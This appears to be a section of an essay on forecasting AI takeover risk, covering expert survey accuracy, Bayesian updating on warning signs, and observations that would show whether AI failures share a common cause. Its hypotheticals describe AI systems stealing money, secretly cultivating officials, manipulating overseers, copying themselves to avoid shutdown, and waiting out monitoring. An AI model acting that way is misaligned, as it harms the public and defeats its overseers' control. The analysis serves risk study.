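Capability milestones, incidents and policy responses test different parts of a model. If the model assumes a shared flaw in training, the forecaster should be able to give a probability that by 2028 investigators will catch one AI system both stealing money and misleading officials. If the model relies on governments to confiscate what AI systems steal, the forecaster should say how likely a government is to do so by then.

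A panel of experts and superforecasters already answers questions of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert expected Americans to report $35 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2028 if AI progress is slow, and $50 billion if it is rapid. The median expert also put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The losses reported for 2028 will therefore be early evidence about which of these two long-range figures applies, though reported losses can also rise because more victims come forward.

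A narrowly worded question can miss relevant evidence. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. Someone modelling takeover mainly wants to know whether governments act at all, which would take a second question. A question can also become unanswerable if a company stops using the measure it depends on. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category.

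Forecasters usually score such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Forecasters should also write down in advance what each result would mean, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that they had expected whatever happened. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted the effects of AI under several hypothetical test results.

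### How forecasters have done

Thirty-eight of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament now have answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the largest surprises concern AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
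| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The researcher Jacob Steinhardt had found the same tendency in forecasts made from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year of his experiment, while superforecasters kept underestimating.

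Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. The forecast was clearly too low, but each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so it's unclear how much the experts underestimated progress.

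In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

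These misses don't justify raising every forecast about AI. Epoch AI surveyed 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, though too high on one coding benchmark (they predicted 88%, and the result was 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62%, and the result was 82%). They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, predicting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when only about 0.6% did. Estimating the likelihood of takeover involves forecasting public reactions as well as capabilities, and skill at one may not carry over to the other.

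The strength of this evidence also depends on how many of the misses were separate mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts see the misses on AI progress as one large correlated failure. In the tournament, the domain experts gave the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The evidence favours the experts' outlook by about 65 to 1 if we treat the outcomes as independent and multiply the four ratios, but by only about 3 to 1 if one surprise about the general pace of AI explains all four.

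### Near-term accuracy and long-term risk

So far, forecasters' short-run accuracy has not predicted their views on long-term risk. In the tournament, the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This was a weak test. The participant groups differed little in accuracy, and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so near-term accuracy may still turn out to matter. Until it does, sceptics can't use superforecasters' low estimates to dismiss a high one, and worried people can't claim the benchmark results vindicate theirs. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

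Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster should still check whether an elaborate takeover model predicts next year's incidents better than extending the current trend does. The no-change rule is useless as a standard for forecasts of takeover itself, because it will score perfectly every year until a takeover happens.

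### One sign and two totals

When a warning sign appears, the links in the model determine how far the forecaster should revise the estimate. Suppose investigators discover that an AI system has secretly cultivated the officials who control its access to government computers. Assume for illustration that this sign is three times as likely if danger is present as if it isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of three. To revise a probability, the forecaster converts it to odds, multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

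In the model with independent pathways, "danger" means that persuasion would end in takeover, while in the common-cause model, a sign of danger is evidence of the shared flaw in training. The starting figures are the earlier 10%, 6% and 4%.

| | Independent pathways | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| What the sign is evidence for | Persuasion would succeed | The flaw exists |
| Probability before | 4% | 20% |
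| Odds before | 4 to 96 | 20 to 80 |
| Odds after multiplying by 3 | 12 to 96 | 60 to 80 |
| Probability after | 11.1% | 42.9% |
| Self-improvement | Stays at 10% | 10% to 21.4% |
| Resource expansion | Stays at 6% | 6% to 12.9% |
| Persuasion | 4% to 11.1% | 4% to 8.6% |
| **Total** | **18.8% to 24.8%** | **14.4% to 30.9%** |

The new totals are:

1 − (0.90 × 0.94 × 0.889) = 24.8%

42.9% × [1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8)] = 30.9%

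The common-cause model gave the lower total before the discovery but now gives the higher one. The probability of the persuasion pathway rises less in that model, but the probabilities of the other two pathways more than double, even though nobody has seen an AI system steal money or redesign itself.

Even if the scenarios share a common cause, the sign might show only that this system is unusually persuasive. If the model includes the flaw but the sign is three times as likely when persuasion would succeed, the probability of the flaw rises to only 25.9% and the total to 20.7%. The forecaster therefore has to specify both which event the sign is evidence for and how strong that evidence is. In the common-cause column, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would give a total of 19.6%, and a ratio of 10 would give 51.4%. Developers could roughly estimate the ratio by deliberately training some AI systems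 to have bad goals and comparing how often the sign appears in those and in ordinary systems.

A second sign from the same investigation usually deserves much less weight. Multiplying by three again would take the total to 49.8%, but if the system cultivated two officials for the same reason, the second adds little evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that its researchers don't know how closely their early indicators are related, or how people would revise their estimates if several occurred together.

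An incident can change the danger as well as reveal it. In one Forecasting Research Institute study, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030 than if they didn't. In another, a similar group of worried participants said that a series of increasingly deadly incidents would lower their estimates, mostly because people would respond. When a reader asked about the difference, the institute noted that only four to six experts had answered each question in the first study, and that they may have expected that kind of incident to provoke a weaker response. In the example, new defences would have to cut the chance of takeover in a world with the flaw from 72% to about 34% just to bring the total back to 14.4%.

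### What quiet years show

Each year without a takeover is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the world is dangerous, with a 4% chance of takeover each year, or fairly safe, with a 0.5% chance. The chance of five years passing without a takeover is 82% in the dangerous world and 98% in the fairly safe one. After five such years, the forecaster's probability that the world is dangerous should fall only from 50% to 46%.

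Years without an AI takeover are weaker evidence of low risk because AI systems are becoming more capable. An AI system of 2015 could not have taken over whether the risk was high or low, so the absence of a takeover that year isn't evidence for either. Only years in which AI systems could plausibly have succeeded count, and even those are limited evidence about the future, because the systems of five years from now will probably be more capable.

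Selection effects are a separate difficulty. A takeover that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so people looking back will never find one in their past, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors should treat their survival as evidence of safety. Some say they should, because safe worlds have more survivors, while others object that survivors could not have observed anything else. The problem is less severe for takeover than for extinction, since people might survive a takeover and know about it. It also makes little difference in the example, where the dispute is only over whether the answer is 46% or 50%.

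Even after a run of clumsy, failed takeover attempts, AI systems that haven't yet acted may still pose a serious threat. The systems that act first will tend to be those that most overestimated their chances, so early attempts may fail more often than later ones. And if monitoring is good, a patient system has more reason to wait.

A forecast with a fixed deadline should fall as time passes, even if nobody learns anything new. With the earlier constant hazard of 2% a year, five years without a takeover lower the ten-year forecast from 18.1% to 9.5%. If the hazard instead rises from 1% to 3%, the forecast falls only to 13.9%. Both forecasts drop because less time is left, so it is a mistake to present the drop as good news about AI safety.

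The absence of the steps that would precede a takeover can be more informative than the absence of a takeover itself. For example, the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration would become less worried if, despite years of progress in AI, evaluators had not found by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down.

How much the estimate should fall when the sign doesn't appear depends on how often the sign would appear if the flaw existed. Suppose it appears 90% of the time if the flaw exists and 30% if it doesn't. Not seeing it then lowers the common-cause total from 14.4% to 2.5%. If the chances are 30% and 10%, the likelihood ratio for seeing the sign is still three, but not seeing it lowers the total only to 11.7%. Secretive companies and AI systems that hide their behaviour make the second case more realistic.

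### Observations that would separate the models

Some evidence is more useful for estimating how the pathways are linked than how dangerous they are. The most useful evidence of this kind would come from correcting one failure and checking whether others change. If developers train an AI system to stop deceiving people and it also stops trying to steal, the two failures probably had a common cause.

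| Observation | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Fixing one failure in an AI system also reduces others | A common cause |
| Fixing one failure leaves the others unchanged | Separate causes |
| Blocking one route leads to more attempts on another | Substitution |
| The same few systems account for most kinds of failure | A common cause within those systems |
| Systems from different developers fail in the same situations | A cause shared across the industry |
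| Agents given more money win more support, but only when they can spend it on influence | An enabling link from resources to persuasion |
| Incidents lead to stronger defences, and similar incidents become rarer | Warning incidents that reduce later risk |

Testing a repair requires a comparison, because any extra training might make a system more cautious or less capable, which would reduce several failures at once even if they shared no flaw. Developers could give a second copy the same amount of training on something unrelated and see whether its thefts fall as much as the repaired copy's. They should also test situations that the repair didn't cover, since the system may have learned only to avoid behaviour that its trainers can detect.

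Suppose a forecaster starts with equal confidence in the common-cause and independent models. A repair of this kind has a 60% chance of succeeding if the common-cause model is right and a 10% chance if the independent model is right, so a success raises confidence in a common cause from 50% to 86%. If the result reveals nothing else about the danger, the total risk averaged across the two models falls only from 16.6% to 15.0%. The advice changes more, because money spent on the shared flaw now looks more likely to protect against all three pathways.

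Clustering is easier to measure. Suppose 50 of 500 tested versions of a model try to steal and 20 try to manipulate their overseers. If the two failures are independent, about two versions should do both. Finding ten would suggest a link, though researchers would still have to check whether those ten were simply the most capable versions.

Researchers can also test forecasters in simulated worlds that can be rerun. Astral Codex Ten describes work by the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a strategy game in which experimenters can reload a saved position, change one thing, and see how the outcomes differ. The aim is to test whether AI forecasters can tell causes from correlations, though good results in a game wouldn't show that they understand governments. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but about a year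 ago they did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind that a model of linked pathways needs answered.

Evidence about responses has to come from real institutions. Some of the institute's panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. *Will there be warning shots*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a large and fairly clear warning might lead to a minimal response or one that backfires, as many people think happened with COVID-19. These views imply different responses to the next serious incident. New rules alone would not show that defences were stronger, so a forecaster could check after a year whether governments had passed binding rules, whether developers had followed them, and whether the weakness behind the incident was still there.

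Some observations would settle the argument too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* mentions a researcher who would change their mind if an AI system took control of a data centre, but by then people might be unable to take it back. It is better to agree on weaker signs that can appear in time to act.

### Questions for someone else's estimate

A completed reporting template tells a reviewer what an estimate covers. These questions test whether its parts fit together:

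| Question | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|
| Could two people disagree about whether the event had happened by the date? | A vague definition, or one that mixes takeover with other catastrophes |
| Where would a takeover involving both theft and persuasion go? | Counting it twice or not at all |
| What share of the risk comes from pathways nobody has listed? | Treating a list of known dangers as complete |
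| Does each pathway's figure already include help from the others? | Confusing conditional with marginal probabilities |
| If one pathway proved more dangerous than expected, which other figures would change? | Assuming independence without noticing |
| Does the total survive merging or splitting a few steps? | An answer that depends on the format |
| Did the author pool experts' whole models or average their parts? | Losing the dependence that comes from not knowing whom to believe |
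| What does the model predict for the next two years? | An estimate that no evidence could contradict |
| Which finding would lower the estimate, and by how much? | Treating both incidents and their absence as bad news |
| Was an incident already included in the starting figure? | Using the same evidence twice |

It helps to ask these questions before looking at the total. A reviewer who already thinks the answer is too high will look harder for the faults that raised it than for those that lowered it.
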